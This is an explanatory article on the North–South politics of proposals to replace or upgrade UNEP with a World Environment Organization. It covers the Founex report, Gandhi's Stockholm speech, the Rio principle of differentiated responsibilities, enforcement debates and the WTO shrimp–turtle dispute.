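# North–South politics of reforming international environmental institutions

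## What was the World Environment Organization meant to be?

Governments and scholars have proposed a World Environment Organization many times since 1970, but it has never been created. It would replace or upgrade the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN's main environmental body. The proposals use many names, including Global Environment Organization and United Nations Environment Organization (UNEO), and differ considerably over how much power the new body should have. Developed countries (the North) and developing countries (the South) have argued over the idea for decades, and governments within each camp have also disagreed.

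The UN General Assembly created UNEP on 15 December 1972, acting on the results of that year's Stockholm conference on the human environment. Kostakos points out that other UN bodies, including the food and weather organizations, already did environmental work. According to *International Sustainable Development Governance*, a 2002 United Nations University report by Dodds, Chambers and colleagues, governments had discussed a central agency before Stockholm but thought it too hard to persuade existing organizations to give up authority. So they gave UNEP a small secretariat in Nairobi, a voluntary fund and the modest job of prompting other UN bodies to take up environmental projects and coordinating that work.

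### Programme or specialized agency

Much of the later dispute is about legal status. UNEP is a UN programme, a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, whereas the World Health Organization (WHO) is a specialized agency, an autonomous organization with its own treaty. Before the 2012 Rio+20 summit, UNEP's legal division explained this difference in *The Environmental Dimension of IFSD* (institutional framework for sustainable development).

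| | UN programme, such as UNEP | Specialized agency, such as WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A General Assembly resolution | A treaty that each member ratifies |
| Membership | All UN members, automatically | Only the states that join |
| Independence | The General Assembly approves its budget and work, and the UN appoints its head | Its members decide on budget and work, and appoint the head |
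| Money | Mainly voluntary contributions, with a little from the UN regular budget | Usually assessed contributions, which members must pay on an agreed scale, plus voluntary ones |
| Treaties | Can support negotiations but cannot adopt a treaty | Can adopt treaties and offer them to states |

The table makes agency status look more advantageous than it is. On funding, for example, no rule requires a specialized agency to have assessed contributions, and the agencies for telecommunications, post and intellectual property let members choose their own contribution class. A UN programme that becomes an agency also loses its share of the UN regular budget. UNEP would have lost little, about $12.9 million in 2008–09, or roughly 3 percent of its expected income.

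The proposal's weakest point is the organization's authority over other bodies. The parties to each environmental treaty meet in their own conference and make their own decisions. UNEP's lawyers thought these conferences would have to take an agency's recommendations into account. Fauchald (2010), in *International Environmental Governance*, a legal study for the Norwegian environment ministry, examined 15 global treaties with links to UNEP and concluded more cautiously that a new organization could advise the treaty bodies freely, but that governments would generally have to amend the treaties before it could instruct them. Membership would also differ. The treaties had between 114 and 196 parties, while a new organization would bind only the states that joined it, so states outside a treaty could end up voting on its affairs.

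UNEO usually means UNEP converted into a specialized agency, but UNEP's lawyers also used the name for an upgraded body that would stay under the General Assembly. The UN Industrial Development Organization is a precedent for the second arrangement. Developing countries pushed for a specialized agency for industry in the 1960s, but the organization they got was a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, and it became a specialized agency about two decades later. So the South had no objection to specialized agencies as such.

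### Three designs

The political scientist Frank Biermann, a prominent advocate of reform, has sorted the proposals by how far they would go. *Environmental policy integration and the architecture of global environmental governance* (Biermann, Davies and van der Grijp, 2009) describes three main designs, which would upgrade UNEP, merge the treaties and their secretariats into one organization, or create a body that can enforce its decisions.

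Upgrading UNEP would turn it into an agency like WHO or the International Labour Organization and leave all other bodies unchanged. Its assembly could adopt new treaties and perhaps approve some regulations by qualified majority. The agency could also run projects in developing countries, which UNEP's mandate as a "catalyst" largely kept it from doing.

Upgrading UNEP to a World Environment Organization would give a poor country a permanent seat in the governing assembly and perhaps more practical help at home. In return, the country would have to ratify a treaty and might have to pay a fixed contribution. The guaranteed seat had some value in 2010, when UNEP's Governing Council had 58 elected seats for the 192 countries in the UN, but governments have since opened UNEP's governing body to all UN members. Parties to the existing treaties would still meet separately, so a country with two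 or three environmental diplomats would have as many meetings to attend as before.

The merger is the design that addresses this problem. It is modeled on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers many trade agreements. In *Institutional reform of international environmental policy*, Biermann and Simonis (2000) proposed dissolving UNEP, the UN's Commission on Sustainable Development and the Global Environment Facility (a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries) into a new organization, which would also take in the larger treaty secretariats.

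Without such a merger, according to Nyekwere's *Global Environmental Governance Reform*, poor states cannot afford to send enough experts to follow the "travelling diplomatic circus" of environmental negotiations. Ozone negotiators alone have met in at least eleven cities, from Vienna to Ouagadougou. If the negotiations were all held in one place, a poor state could keep a permanent "environmental embassy" there and build up expertise. Biermann's *Reforming Global Environmental Governance* adds that common reporting rules across treaties would reduce the paperwork.

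These gains are plausible, but they depend on how the organization is designed. Dodds and colleagues warn that holding treaty meetings side by side or back to back could increase the load on developing countries' delegations, since a delegation of two cannot cover four meetings at once. They also doubt the comparison with the WTO, whose agreements already belonged to one system before governments consolidated them. The WTO required members to accept a package of agreements, and an environmental body with the same rule would require poor countries that joined to accept obligations they had so far chosen to avoid. The World Intellectual Property Organization seems to them a closer model because its members need not join all 21 treaties it oversees.

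Under the enforcement design, an organization could decide by majority and punish states that broke their commitments, for instance with trade sanctions. Versions of this design include a world environment court and an "environmental security council". In *GEO-Politics*, Gresser called for a Global Environmental Organization to enforce the promises governments had made at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Governments came closest to the idea in the 1989 Declaration of The Hague, in which 24 of them asked for an authority that could act to protect the atmosphere without unanimous agreement. Almost half the signatories were developing countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. France was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to sign.

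Weak states have the most to fear from an organization with strong enforcement powers. Biermann and Simonis, who wanted a new organization, argued that in practice it could use such powers only against developing countries, which would respond by staying out or fighting to dilute the standards. A country with a handful of environmental officials would also have to document its compliance and defend it against far better staffed opponents. Biermann and colleagues thought the approach unrealistic, and few governments have backed it. It mattered more because of the suspicion it created, since developing countries had much more reason to fear imposed standards from an enforcement body than from an upgraded UNEP.

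These designs leave open how members would vote, which may matter more to a small country than the legal form. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, while the World Bank weights votes by money. Biermann and Simonis preferred a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups. The ozone treaty already had such a rule, under which decisions needed the votes of two-thirds of all parties, including more than half of the developing countries and more than half of the industrialized ones. Neither side could then outvote the other, though a single poor state would still depend on its group.

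### The case for a new body

Supporters of a World Environment Organization complain of scattered treaties, weak authority and unstable funding. Nyekwere cites a UN count of more than 500 environmental agreements, and Biermann and Simonis describe how two of them can conflict: the Kyoto Protocol's credits for carbon that forests absorb could reward a country for replacing species-rich forest with fast-growing trees, contrary to the aims of biodiversity policy. A chapter in Biermann and Bauer's 2005 edited collection contrasts UNEP with the UN's agencies for labour, shipping and agriculture; UNEP cannot adopt treaties on its own initiative, has no predictable income and answers to the UN's Economic and Social Council. Daniel Esty, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, approached the question through trade policy. Esty (1994), in *Greening the GATT*, named after the trade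 agreement that preceded the WTO, recommended a Global Environmental Organization to help governments pursue trade and environmental goals together. His *A Global Environment Organization* presented it as a possible fourth pillar of the economic order that governments built after the Second World War. Steve Charnovitz, a trade lawyer and another early proponent of organized environmental regulation between governments, wrote one of the papers that Dodds and colleagues used for their report. Dodds and colleagues see some merit in the idea of a counterweight, because pressure from a strong environmental body might make trade officials pay more attention to the environmental effects of their rules.

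Some supporters also claimed that the South would gain most. Biermann's *Strengthening green global governance in a disparate world society* (2002) argues that developing countries could pool their bargaining power in a single high-level forum and use it to win support for regions left out of globalization.

Sceptics reply that reorganization seldom changes policy. Dodds and colleagues thought a new body worthwhile only where governments had already decided to do more, and they feared that governments would upgrade UNEP without giving it more money or authority. They also credited the separate treaties with most of the innovation in environmental law, but admitted that the evidence did not show whether the treaties' independence was the cause. Biermann and Simonis, who supported a new organization, called the costs of poor coordination substantial but conceded that nobody had fully quantified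 them. Other scholars preferred "clustering", in which related treaties share services and coordinate meetings without formally merging, as the conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste have done. The UNEP scholar Maria Ivanova, quoted in Hanschel's *UNEP plus X* (2013), called agency status "not a panacea".

Biermann and colleagues and Nyekwere list many of the proposals. The main ones are these:

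- 1970: George Kennan, the American foreign policy strategist, suggested an International Environmental Agency run by "a small group of advanced nations".
- 1989: The Declaration of The Hague called for an authority to protect the atmosphere.
- 1989: Geoffrey Palmer, New Zealand's prime minister, proposed an environment protection council with binding decisions.
- 1994: Esty recommended a Global Environmental Organization.
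- 1997: Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa jointly proposed a global umbrella organization with UNEP as a major pillar.
- 1998: Biermann and Simonis proposed a World Environment and Development Organization.
- 1999: Renato Ruggiero, head of the WTO, called for an environmental counterpart to his own organization.
- 2003: France circulated a plan to turn UNEP into a specialized agency.
- 2007: The Paris Call for Action renewed the French plan, and a "Group of Friends" of a UNEO formed around it.
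- By 2009: Brazil was seeking support for a combined organization for environment and development.
- 2012: Rio+20 negotiators settled for "strengthening and upgrading" UNEP without agency status, a compromise that Stakeholder Forum's *UNEP Building a New Governance Model for Environmental Sustainability* (2013) credits to a Brazilian diplomat.
- 2021: The idea returned in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (2021).

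### North, South and the Group of 77

Kennan's version left out developing countries. By the 1990s no proposal could get far without them, and at the UN they negotiate mainly through the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven states founded the group in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. It usually takes common positions with China, as "G77 and China". The coalition gives small states more influence than they would have alone, but its members have very different interests, from oil exporters to low-lying islands. Its membership is also political. Biermann and Simonis noted in 2000 that Singapore still belonged to the G77 although it was richer per person than many industrialized countries.

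Both the North and the South have been divided over whether to create a World Environment Organization. In the mid-2000s, IDDRI, a Paris institute for sustainable development policy, found that France and Germany were leading the campaign for a new organization, Britain doubted it was feasible, and the United States opposed it. Most of the G77 also opposed it, but Brazil, South Africa and Singapore supported it. The French plan also had support from many French-speaking developing countries and from Chile, Costa Rica, Ghana and several others.

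Opponents in the South had different reasons from Washington, which disliked new legal and financial constraints. They feared that an organization devoted to the environment would put their economic development second. They expected rich countries to use its standards as conditions for aid and as barriers to trade. Many doubted that it would bring the money and technology that rich countries had been slow to provide. They also worried that it would take UNEP's headquarters away from Nairobi.

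## Why did developing countries insist on development as well as environment?

The worry that environmental policy would hold back economic development is older than UNEP. When Sweden proposed the Stockholm conference in 1968, its ambassador to the UN, Sverker Åström, expected resistance from developing countries. He thought they might suspect rich countries of using the environment to divert attention from poor countries' problems (Johnson 2012, *UNEP The First 40 Years*). Many did, and IISD, a Canadian research institute for sustainable development, describes their unease that the North would dominate the conference and that "green issues" would become an excuse to restrict their development. France and Britain, meanwhile, worried that former colonies would use the conference to ask for more money.

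The Kenyan lawyer and diplomat Donald Kaniaru, who followed the preparations for the 1972 Stockholm conference at the UN, recalls in *The Stockholm Conference and the Birth of the United Nations Environment Programme* that developing countries thought the planned focus on pollution was too narrow. Pollution was mainly a problem for industrialized countries, and rules against it might hold back countries that were trying to industrialize. Developing countries also wanted assurances of additional money and technical help before they would attend. They did attend, but Dialogue Earth's *Stockholm 1972* recounts that the Soviet Union and most of its allies boycotted the conference in a dispute over East Germany's participation.

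### Kennan's club of rich countries

George Kennan suggested leaving developing countries out at a time when Sweden was trying to include them. *To Prevent a World Wasteland* (Kennan 1971, first published in April 1970) proposed an International Environmental Agency outside the UN. About ten leading industrial nations, communist and non-communist, would found it with the Scandinavian countries and perhaps Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Their scientific academies would staff and supervise the agency, so that experts rather than diplomats would make the decisions. It would collect information, coordinate research and promote international standards. It would also work towards rules for places no state governs, such as the high seas and outer space, and Kennan hoped it would one day enforce them.

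He wanted to keep the membership small because a universal body would be slow and would give a share of control to "a host of smaller and less developed countries" that could contribute very little. He also reasoned that the industrial countries caused most of the pollution and had the money and science to deal with it.

Developing countries objected to their exclusion. They agreed with Kennan about who had caused most of the damage, and later made this a central part of their own case, but they concluded that rich countries should pay more, not decide alone. They also had a stake in what the agency would regulate, because the rules Kennan wanted for industrial fishing, tankers and the use of the seabed would affect any country with a coast. He accepted that these rules would need a multilateral treaty, but the club would have done the preparatory work before anyone else had a say.

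### The Founex report

Maurice Strong, whom the UN recruited in 1970 to run the Stockholm conference, had to win over the South. He had been a businessman and then head of Canada's aid agency, and *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972* describes this background as indispensable in convincing developing countries that the conference would not put environmental protection ahead of their interests. In June 1971 he convened a panel of 27 experts at Founex, near Geneva. Gamani Corea, a central banker from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), chaired the panel, whose members included planners, economists and officials from India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Thailand as well as from Europe and the United States. The panel's report is annexed to *Development and Environment* (1971), a paper the UN prepared for the conference.

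The panel argued that rich countries' environmental problems came largely from a high level of economic development, while poor countries' main problems came from too little development: dirty water, bad housing, poor sanitation, malnutrition and disease. These problems threatened people's lives as well as their quality of life. More development would solve most of them, so for poor countries it was "essentially a cure". The panel therefore concluded that concern for the environment should not weaken the world's commitment to development and should lead rich countries to give more aid.

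The panel supported development, but not growth regardless of its consequences. It pointed out that in many countries fast growth had come with rising unemployment and wider income gaps. It also gave examples of development projects that had damaged the land they were meant to improve. In one country, canals irrigated forty million acres in 1949, and ten years later five million had become salty or waterlogged. Good management later restored much of the land. Developing countries could avoid some of the mistakes of industrialized ones, for instance by building public transport before everyone bought a car. But each government had to choose its own priorities and set standards it could afford. The panel did not think outsiders could make these choices by a general rule.

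The experts also worried that rich countries, for their own environmental reasons, might put up trade barriers, spend money on cleaning up at home that would otherwise have gone to aid, or recycle materials that they used to import. They saw opportunities too, since natural products might win back markets from synthetic ones and some industries might move to poorer countries. The UN paper suggested that a country's unused capacity to absorb waste was an economic resource that could give it an advantage in attracting new industry, though it also warned against importing pollution. The paper could not say whether the net effect on poor countries would be good or bad. It described some of their fears as legitimate and said others might be only "the inherent fears of the weak".

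Regional seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut strongly endorsed the Founex report later that year. In December 1971 the General Assembly passed a resolution, *Development and environment* (1971), which stated that no environmental policy should harm the development prospects of developing countries. The vote was 85 to 2, with the United States and Britain against and 34 countries abstaining. Most of Western Europe and the Soviet bloc abstained, but so did Ghana, Liberia, Malawi and Singapore (UN General Assembly voting list, 1972), so even on this question the South was not unanimous. The main American concern seems to have been cost. The National Security Archive, a publisher of declassified American documents, reports that George H. W. Bush, then the US ambassador to the UN, feared a "Big Bill" from developing countries.

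### What Indira Gandhi argued

The best-known statement of the South's position is a line from Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's speech in Stockholm on 14 June 1972: "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" People often quote it as a claim that poverty is the worst form of pollution, but in the full text it is a question. According to *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*, Gandhi addressed the speech to the whole conference. The line was a late addition. A writer compared the speech with a draft in the papers of Gandhi's adviser P. N. Haksar and reported in The Wire Science that the draft did not contain it.

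Gandhi followed the question with the example of people living in and around India's forests. She said they would go on poaching and stripping the vegetation until they had jobs and could buy what they needed, and she did not see how anyone could urge them to protect animals while they were deprived themselves. Her example applies the Founex argument to a particular place. She also repeated, almost word for word, a question from the UN's paper about whether awareness of "one earth" would lead to "one humanity".

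Gandhi was more critical of economic growth in the speech than its famous line suggests. She admitted that India had destroyed forests and wiped out some of its wildlife. She thought the real conflict was between the environment and "reckless exploitation", not between conservation and development, and she criticized production that relied on making and discarding unnecessary goods. Her criticism extended to socialist countries, because she thought all the modern ideologies assumed that people mainly wanted to acquire things.

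She also criticised rich countries, arguing that many of them had become wealthy by dominating other peoples and now warned poor countries against using the same methods. She rejected the idea that population growth was the main problem, because one more person in a rich country consumed as much as many more people in Asia, Africa or Latin America. She described a dispute on India's north-eastern frontier, where tribal elders and anthropologists wanted to protect local customs, while younger people complained that the government was preserving them as "museum pieces". She suggested that poor countries could make the same complaint to rich ones.

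Gandhi's practical requests were modest. She asked rich countries not to use the environment as a new consideration in their trade and political policies, and she wanted scientists to share their findings with all nations without patents. The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi's speech at the UN* (2022), a reprint of the newspaper's original report, led with the warning about trade and politics rather than the line on poverty. Gandhi did not ask for a new organization, and doubted that any organization could bring about the change of values she wanted. But she called for cooperation "on a global scale", so her speech gives little support to arguments against international environmental policy.

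### The Rio settlement

The Stockholm conference dealt with much more than pollution, as developing countries had wanted. UNEP then ran seminars around the world to show that environmental protection and development were compatible. In 1987 a commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's prime minister, popularized the term "sustainable development", meaning development that meets present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The term appealed to both sides because environmentalists could stress "sustainable" and finance ministers could stress "development".

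Governments built the 1992 Rio conference around this idea and named it the UN Conference on Environment and Development. Principle 3 of the Rio Declaration recognizes a right to development, and Principle 4 makes environmental protection "an integral part" of the development process. Under Principle 7, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" because they have contributed differently to environmental damage. In the same principle, developed countries acknowledge their own responsibility, citing the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they command.

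The two grounds for asking more of rich countries can lead to different conclusions. If rich countries owe more because they caused the damage, their duty resembles a debt and does not depend on their generosity. If they owe more because they are richer, the duty might pass to other countries, including China and Brazil, as they grow richer. Developing countries have usually stressed the first ground. The United States said at Rio that it read Principle 7 as describing a special leadership role for developed countries and that it accepted no liability.

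As part of the settlement, developing countries signed up to a long programme of work called Agenda 21 and to new treaties on climate and biodiversity. Developed countries promised money on top of existing aid, and technology on favourable terms. The UN set up the Commission on Sustainable Development to follow up on these commitments. The Commission had 53 elected member states and reported to the UN's Economic and Social Council. It was supposed to bring together economy and environment ministers.

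Principle 7 has remained in dispute ever since. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol put it into practice by giving emission targets only to developed countries, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the Protocol. In *Renewing political commitment fraught with differences*, Chee reported from the 2012 Rio+20 negotiations that the United States wanted to delete every mention of Principle 7, arguing that governments should not single out one Rio principle. Switzerland and Norway were willing to reaffirm the whole Declaration but also did not want to single out the principle. The G77 insisted on including it. Observers thought the group was partly protecting its position in the climate talks, where a weaker text from Rio could be used against it. The final document named the principle, but the South had to negotiate again to keep what it had won twenty years earlier.

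### The case against strengthening only UNEP

By 2001, governments were discussing whether to make UNEP a specialized agency or turn it into a World Environment Organization. The chairman of the G77 asked the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, for a paper. *International Environmental Governance* (Chee and Khor, 2001) sets out what many developing countries feared, and is more favourable to UNEP than its reputation as a Southern critique suggests.

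Developing countries started from the 1992 Rio settlement, which made environmental policy one part of sustainable development, alongside economic and social policy. Since then, aid had fallen when it was supposed to rise, and most of the promised technology had not arrived. Chee and Khor concluded that the main failure was political, because rich countries had not done what they had agreed to do, and that reorganizing institutions would not change that.

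If governments strengthened UNEP and changed nothing else, environment ministers would have a more powerful forum, but no comparable body would represent development and equity. Chee and Khor thought that governments would then at best neglect economic and social issues, and at worst "downgrade" development and equity even when dealing with environmental problems. For example, a stronger environmental body might set a standard without settling who would pay to meet it, and a country that wanted to discuss the cost would have to do so elsewhere.

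The other institutions that could address development looked unpromising for developing countries. Rich countries hold most of the votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the paper argued that developing countries had yet to participate fully in the WTO. Chee and Khor thought that these three institutions had more influence over development than any UN body, and they did not want a reform that left the three untouched.

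Developing countries therefore wanted UNEP to take more account of development and equity in its work, and governments to strengthen economic and social institutions at the same time, above all the Commission on Sustainable Development. They wanted the Commission to have a much larger secretariat and a smaller representative group that would meet throughout the year. They also wanted it to review the policies of the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO at its annual sessions.

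Chee and Khor supported a stronger UNEP on these terms. They suggested opening its Governing Council to all states, which governments later did. They also suggested that assessed contributions cover its administrative costs and that developed countries pay for its operations. They acknowledged that the South would suffer most from environmental damage. They even allowed that a World Environment Organization might have merit, but reported that an overwhelming majority of the governments in the UNEP talks did not favour one.

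They were more cautious about enforcement. Strong monitoring of compliance could help poor countries by showing whether rich ones were paying what they had promised. But if the South had accepted an unfair agreement, strong enforcement would make things worse. Chee and Khor also feared that in practice only developing countries would be monitored.

The paper's weakness is that it made a stronger UNEP conditional on governments also rebalancing the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO. Delegates in the UNEP talks could change UNEP but had no power over those institutions, so the condition might never be met. A government that disliked environmental regulation for other reasons could therefore support the demand for parallel reform without expecting anything to come of it.

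In *The Case against a New International Environmental Organization* (2003), Adil Najam, a scholar of the South's role in environmental politics, argued that supporters of a new organization confused organizations with governance. He thought the problem was that states lacked the will to act and to pay, and that governments that had neglected UNEP would neglect its successor too. In his view, UNEP had done rather well with few resources. He also argued that a long debate about structure would distract from the promises made at Rio, and that a body devoted only to the environment would move away from the compromise on sustainable development that had persuaded the South to take part.

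Najam's point about political will is hard to rebut, and even supporters of a new agency have conceded that legal status alone would not solve the problem. But this point shows only that a new organization would not be enough. The case that it would do harm depends on his other claim, that it would draw attention and money away from development, which is much harder to demonstrate because the organization was never created.

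### Was the suspicion justified?

Maria Ivanova finds no evidence of a Northern plan to stunt the South's development, but notes that some of the rhetoric about development served military governments. Brazil, which was under military rule in 1972, was among the most vocal defenders of the right to industrialize. The principle that outsiders should not interfere with development was useful to such a government whether or not the development helped the poor. The Founex panel and Gandhi had both warned that growth could leave poor people behind, but diplomats defending national sovereignty had little reason to repeat that warning.

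Still, developing countries had good reason to expect neglect, though some of them exaggerated when they called it deliberate. Kennan's essay shows no ill will toward poor countries, but the agency he designed gave them no seat and put conservation first. Rich countries did not set out to keep anyone poor, but they later let aid fall after promising more of it, and some tried to remove the principle that they owed more.

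Supporters of an environmental agency object instead that the broad framing diluted environmental work. Kennan made an early version of this argument in 1970. Many people at the UN already thought that development organizations should build environmental protection into their work from the start. Kennan disagreed, arguing that "what is needed here is a watchdog" and that an organization with other duties would be easily distracted from that role. He wanted countries to exploit only the resources that conservation did not require. After Rio, advocates of an agency complained that making sustainable development everybody's responsibility had left the environment without a strong body of its own.

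The case for a specialist environmental body has some merit, and Chee and Khor themselves wanted UNEP to remain the UN's leading advocate for the environment even if environment and development were integrated. But Kennan's order of priorities would have been unacceptable to almost any poor country, and no agreement on forests, wildlife or, later, climate could be effective without poor countries. Some advocates tried to avoid choosing between environment and development. Biermann and Simonis put "Development" into the name of the organization they proposed, and Brazil later sought support for a combined body. A combined organization would have met poor countries' objection in principle, but it would also have had to find a place among the UN's existing development agencies, which did not want to give up their work.

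### The Commission and its successor

The South's argument relied heavily on the Commission on Sustainable Development, because it was supposed to keep environment and development together. By 2001 Chee and Khor, who wanted to strengthen the Commission, described it as a useful meeting place that had not lived up to expectations. It had opened its debates to companies, unions and campaign groups. Because its decisions were not binding, governments could talk fairly freely, but nobody checked whether they did what they had agreed. Each subject came up only once every few years, and there had been no progress on money or technology. The Commission had also largely failed to attract ministers who needed persuading, since most of those who came were already responsible for the environment.

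Governments moved the Commission to two-year work cycles after the 2002 Johannesburg summit but did not give it the powers or staff that Chee and Khor had wanted. A 2007 session on energy and climate change ended without an agreed outcome, as did a 2011 session on transport, chemicals, waste and consumption.

At Rio+20, governments decided to replace the Commission on Sustainable Development with the High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development, which first met in September 2013. All UN members can take part in its annual meetings, and heads of government attend every fourth year. Since 2016 its main task has been to follow up on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals for 2030 that governments adopted in 2015. The goals cover poverty, health and jobs as well as climate and oceans, and in this sense the South's view of the environment has become the official one.

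The Forum has been better than the Commission at getting governments to attend and report. Nearly every UN member has presented at least one voluntary review of its own progress, although the United States has not. But governments write these reviews and decide what to include, and the Forum cannot require a country to change its policies or pay for anything. In July 2025 the United States, which had rejected the goals earlier that year, voted against the Forum's ministerial declaration, but a large majority adopted it. Heads of government are next due to meet at the Forum in 2027. The Forum discusses finance and trade, but like the Commission it has no authority over the World Bank, the IMF or the WTO.

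## Would a stronger environmental body have meant aid conditions and trade barriers?

Many developing countries also suspected that rich countries would use a stronger environmental body against them. A donor or lender could refuse money to a country that fell short of an environmental standard, and an importing country could refuse its goods. Both practices are forms of green conditionality. Conditions on aid and loans matter most to poor countries that depend on outside money, while trade barriers matter to every exporter, including China, India and Brazil.

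A World Environment Organization could have contributed to aid conditions or trade barriers without lending or importing anything itself. If it set standards, a bank could write them into its loan contracts and a government could copy them into its import rules. If it monitored compliance, lenders and importing countries could use its reports to decide which countries to penalize. If it could authorize sanctions, as in the enforcement design, an importing country would not have to defend a trade barrier on its own.

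### Why the name recalled the WTO

Zakri Abdul Hamid, science adviser to Malaysia's prime minister, supported a World Environment Organization but knew its name was a problem. Before the 2012 Rio+20 summit, he wrote that the phrase "world organisation" often made diplomats from developing countries think of another World Trade Organization, which they certainly did not need.

The WTO, founded in 1995, can allow a country that wins a trade case to retaliate with tariffs if the loser does not comply. No environmental treaty had a comparable system. In their 2001 paper for the G77, Chee and Khor accepted that it was legitimate to be concerned about this gap and about the contrast with the IMF and the World Bank, which could attach conditions to loans. But they thought the WTO was undemocratic and its agreements unbalanced. They complained that its patent rules, for example, had put much clean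 technology beyond the reach of developing countries. A proposal for an environmental organization as strong as the WTO was therefore unlikely to reassure them.

Esty had made this comparison in 1994. In 1991, a panel under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, had sided with Mexico against an American ban on tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins, and environmentalists were angry that trade officials could judge a conservation law. Esty proposed an environmental counterpart to the trade system, where governments would agree on common standards and settle environmental disputes. He hoped this would also protect trade, because governments that had agreed on rules would have less reason to impose their own. But he accepted the use of trade measures to enforce environmental agreements.

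A counterweight to the WTO was an alarming prospect for exporters because it would need comparable power, and would presumably use it to support governments that wanted to restrict trade for environmental reasons. Mexico had just relied on the trade rules to defend its tuna exports. Developing countries complained about the trade system, but they could lose this kind of protection if a second organization were able to override it.

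Still, Chee and Khor agreed with part of Esty's argument. They did not want the WTO to become the arbiter of environmental treaties, and they reported that some governments used bilateral pressure to make WTO rules prevail over those treaties. They wanted UNEP and the Commission on Sustainable Development to discuss trade and influence trade policy too, and they thought a stronger UNEP could help balance the system. But they were much more wary than Esty of an environmental body that could punish countries.

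### The argument over enforcement

One suggestion at the 2001 talks on UNEP's future was a supervisory body that would review countries' reports and reveal which countries had failed to comply with their treaties. Chee and Khor accepted that monitoring could hold rich countries to their promises, but urged caution because a "bad" agreement with strong enforcement would be "the worst of both worlds".

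The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A poor country that has signed an agreement it cannot afford to carry out may escape the worst consequences if nobody checks. But weak enforcement also lets rich countries break their promises, which developing countries have complained about more than almost anything else. So the argument is a good reason to settle an agreement's terms before strengthening enforcement, but it gives little support to weak enforcement in general.

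Chee and Khor also worried that a compliance system would end up monitoring only developing countries. This could happen even if nobody intended it. A duty to control wildlife exports falls on a particular government, and outsiders can check whether it has the necessary laws and permits. But rich countries have usually promised money as a group, so no single donor is clearly at fault when the total falls short.

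Existing treaties show that monitoring can fall on either developing or developed countries. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a committee of member states can recommend that other members stop trading wildlife with a country that breaks the rules. Most of the countries it has singled out are developing ones, although it also recommended suspending wildlife trade with Italy in 1992. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had emission targets, so the enforcement branch could penalize only them. In 2001 Chee and Khor feared that some Northern governments would not accept a fair share of developing-country members on the body that judged them. Later that year, governments adopted rules that gave developing countries strong representation and required decisions to have majority support among both developed-country and developing-country members.

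In 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece from the Protocol's carbon trading because of faults in its emissions reporting, and it later took similar action against several eastern European countries. It was much less effective against a government prepared to leave. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it faced no penalty. Kyoto therefore counters the fear that only poor countries would face monitoring, but it suggests that a rich country can avoid the consequences more easily than a poor country that needs aid or export markets.

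The suspicion of monitoring persisted. In the spring of 2012, the EU proposed voluntary, periodic reviews in which governments would assess one another's progress on sustainable development, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 April* (2012). The G77 opposed the reviews because it was unclear how they would work, and the United States opposed them too.

### Would a new body have punished anyone?

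Zakri responded to the comparison with the WTO by arguing that most UN specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), are unlike the WTO and mainly consult governments and help them meet commitments they have already accepted. He wanted an environmental organization of this kind, with one vote per country and a branch for technical help.

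He was right about the most common proposal, since a UNEP upgraded to a specialized agency would have had no power to impose tariffs or withhold loans. But an agency's work can affect trade without such powers. WHO and the FAO jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which has written voluntary food standards since the 1960s. Codex still cannot punish anyone, but in 1995 the WTO's agreement on food safety made its standards a legal benchmark in trade disputes. Import rules that conform to them normally comply with the agreement, while a government that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically.

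Environmental standards could have acquired the same role. They would then have helped importing countries defend restrictions that matched them, as developing countries feared, but also helped exporters challenge stricter ones. Whether a poor country gained or lost would have depended largely on how strict the standards were, and with one vote per country, the South would have had considerable influence over that.

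Supporters of a new organization also argued that somebody has to decide disputes over trade and the environment, and that without a strong environmental body, trade tribunals decide them.

### Shrimp and turtles

The best-known example involves shrimp. Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles in their nets, so American boats had to use a turtle excluder device, a grid with an opening through which turtles can escape. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles comparably. The government at first applied the ban only to the Caribbean region and the western Atlantic, and gave countries there three years to adapt. After environmental groups won a lawsuit, it extended the ban to the rest of the world in 1996 with about four months' notice. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

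The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against the United States in October 1998. The judges decided that turtles qualified for trade law's exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. They relied partly on environmental treaties, including CITES, which lists every species of sea turtle as threatened with extinction. But they found that the United States had applied the ban in an unjustified way. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme that it used at home. It had turned away shrimp caught with excluder devices if the exporting country as a whole lacked approval. It had also negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to do so with the four Asian countries.

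The United States then relaxed its requirements, offered technical help and opened talks on an agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, but kept the ban. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

Both sides can use this case. Developing countries won the first ruling and better treatment, but they did not establish that a rich country may never close its market because of how another country fishes. CITES helped the American case, which supports the fear that global environmental rules can justify trade barriers. But no world environmental organization was involved in the dispute. One country's law created the barrier, and the judges mainly demanded that this country negotiate with those it affected. An environmental body could have organized those negotiations before the ban took effect.

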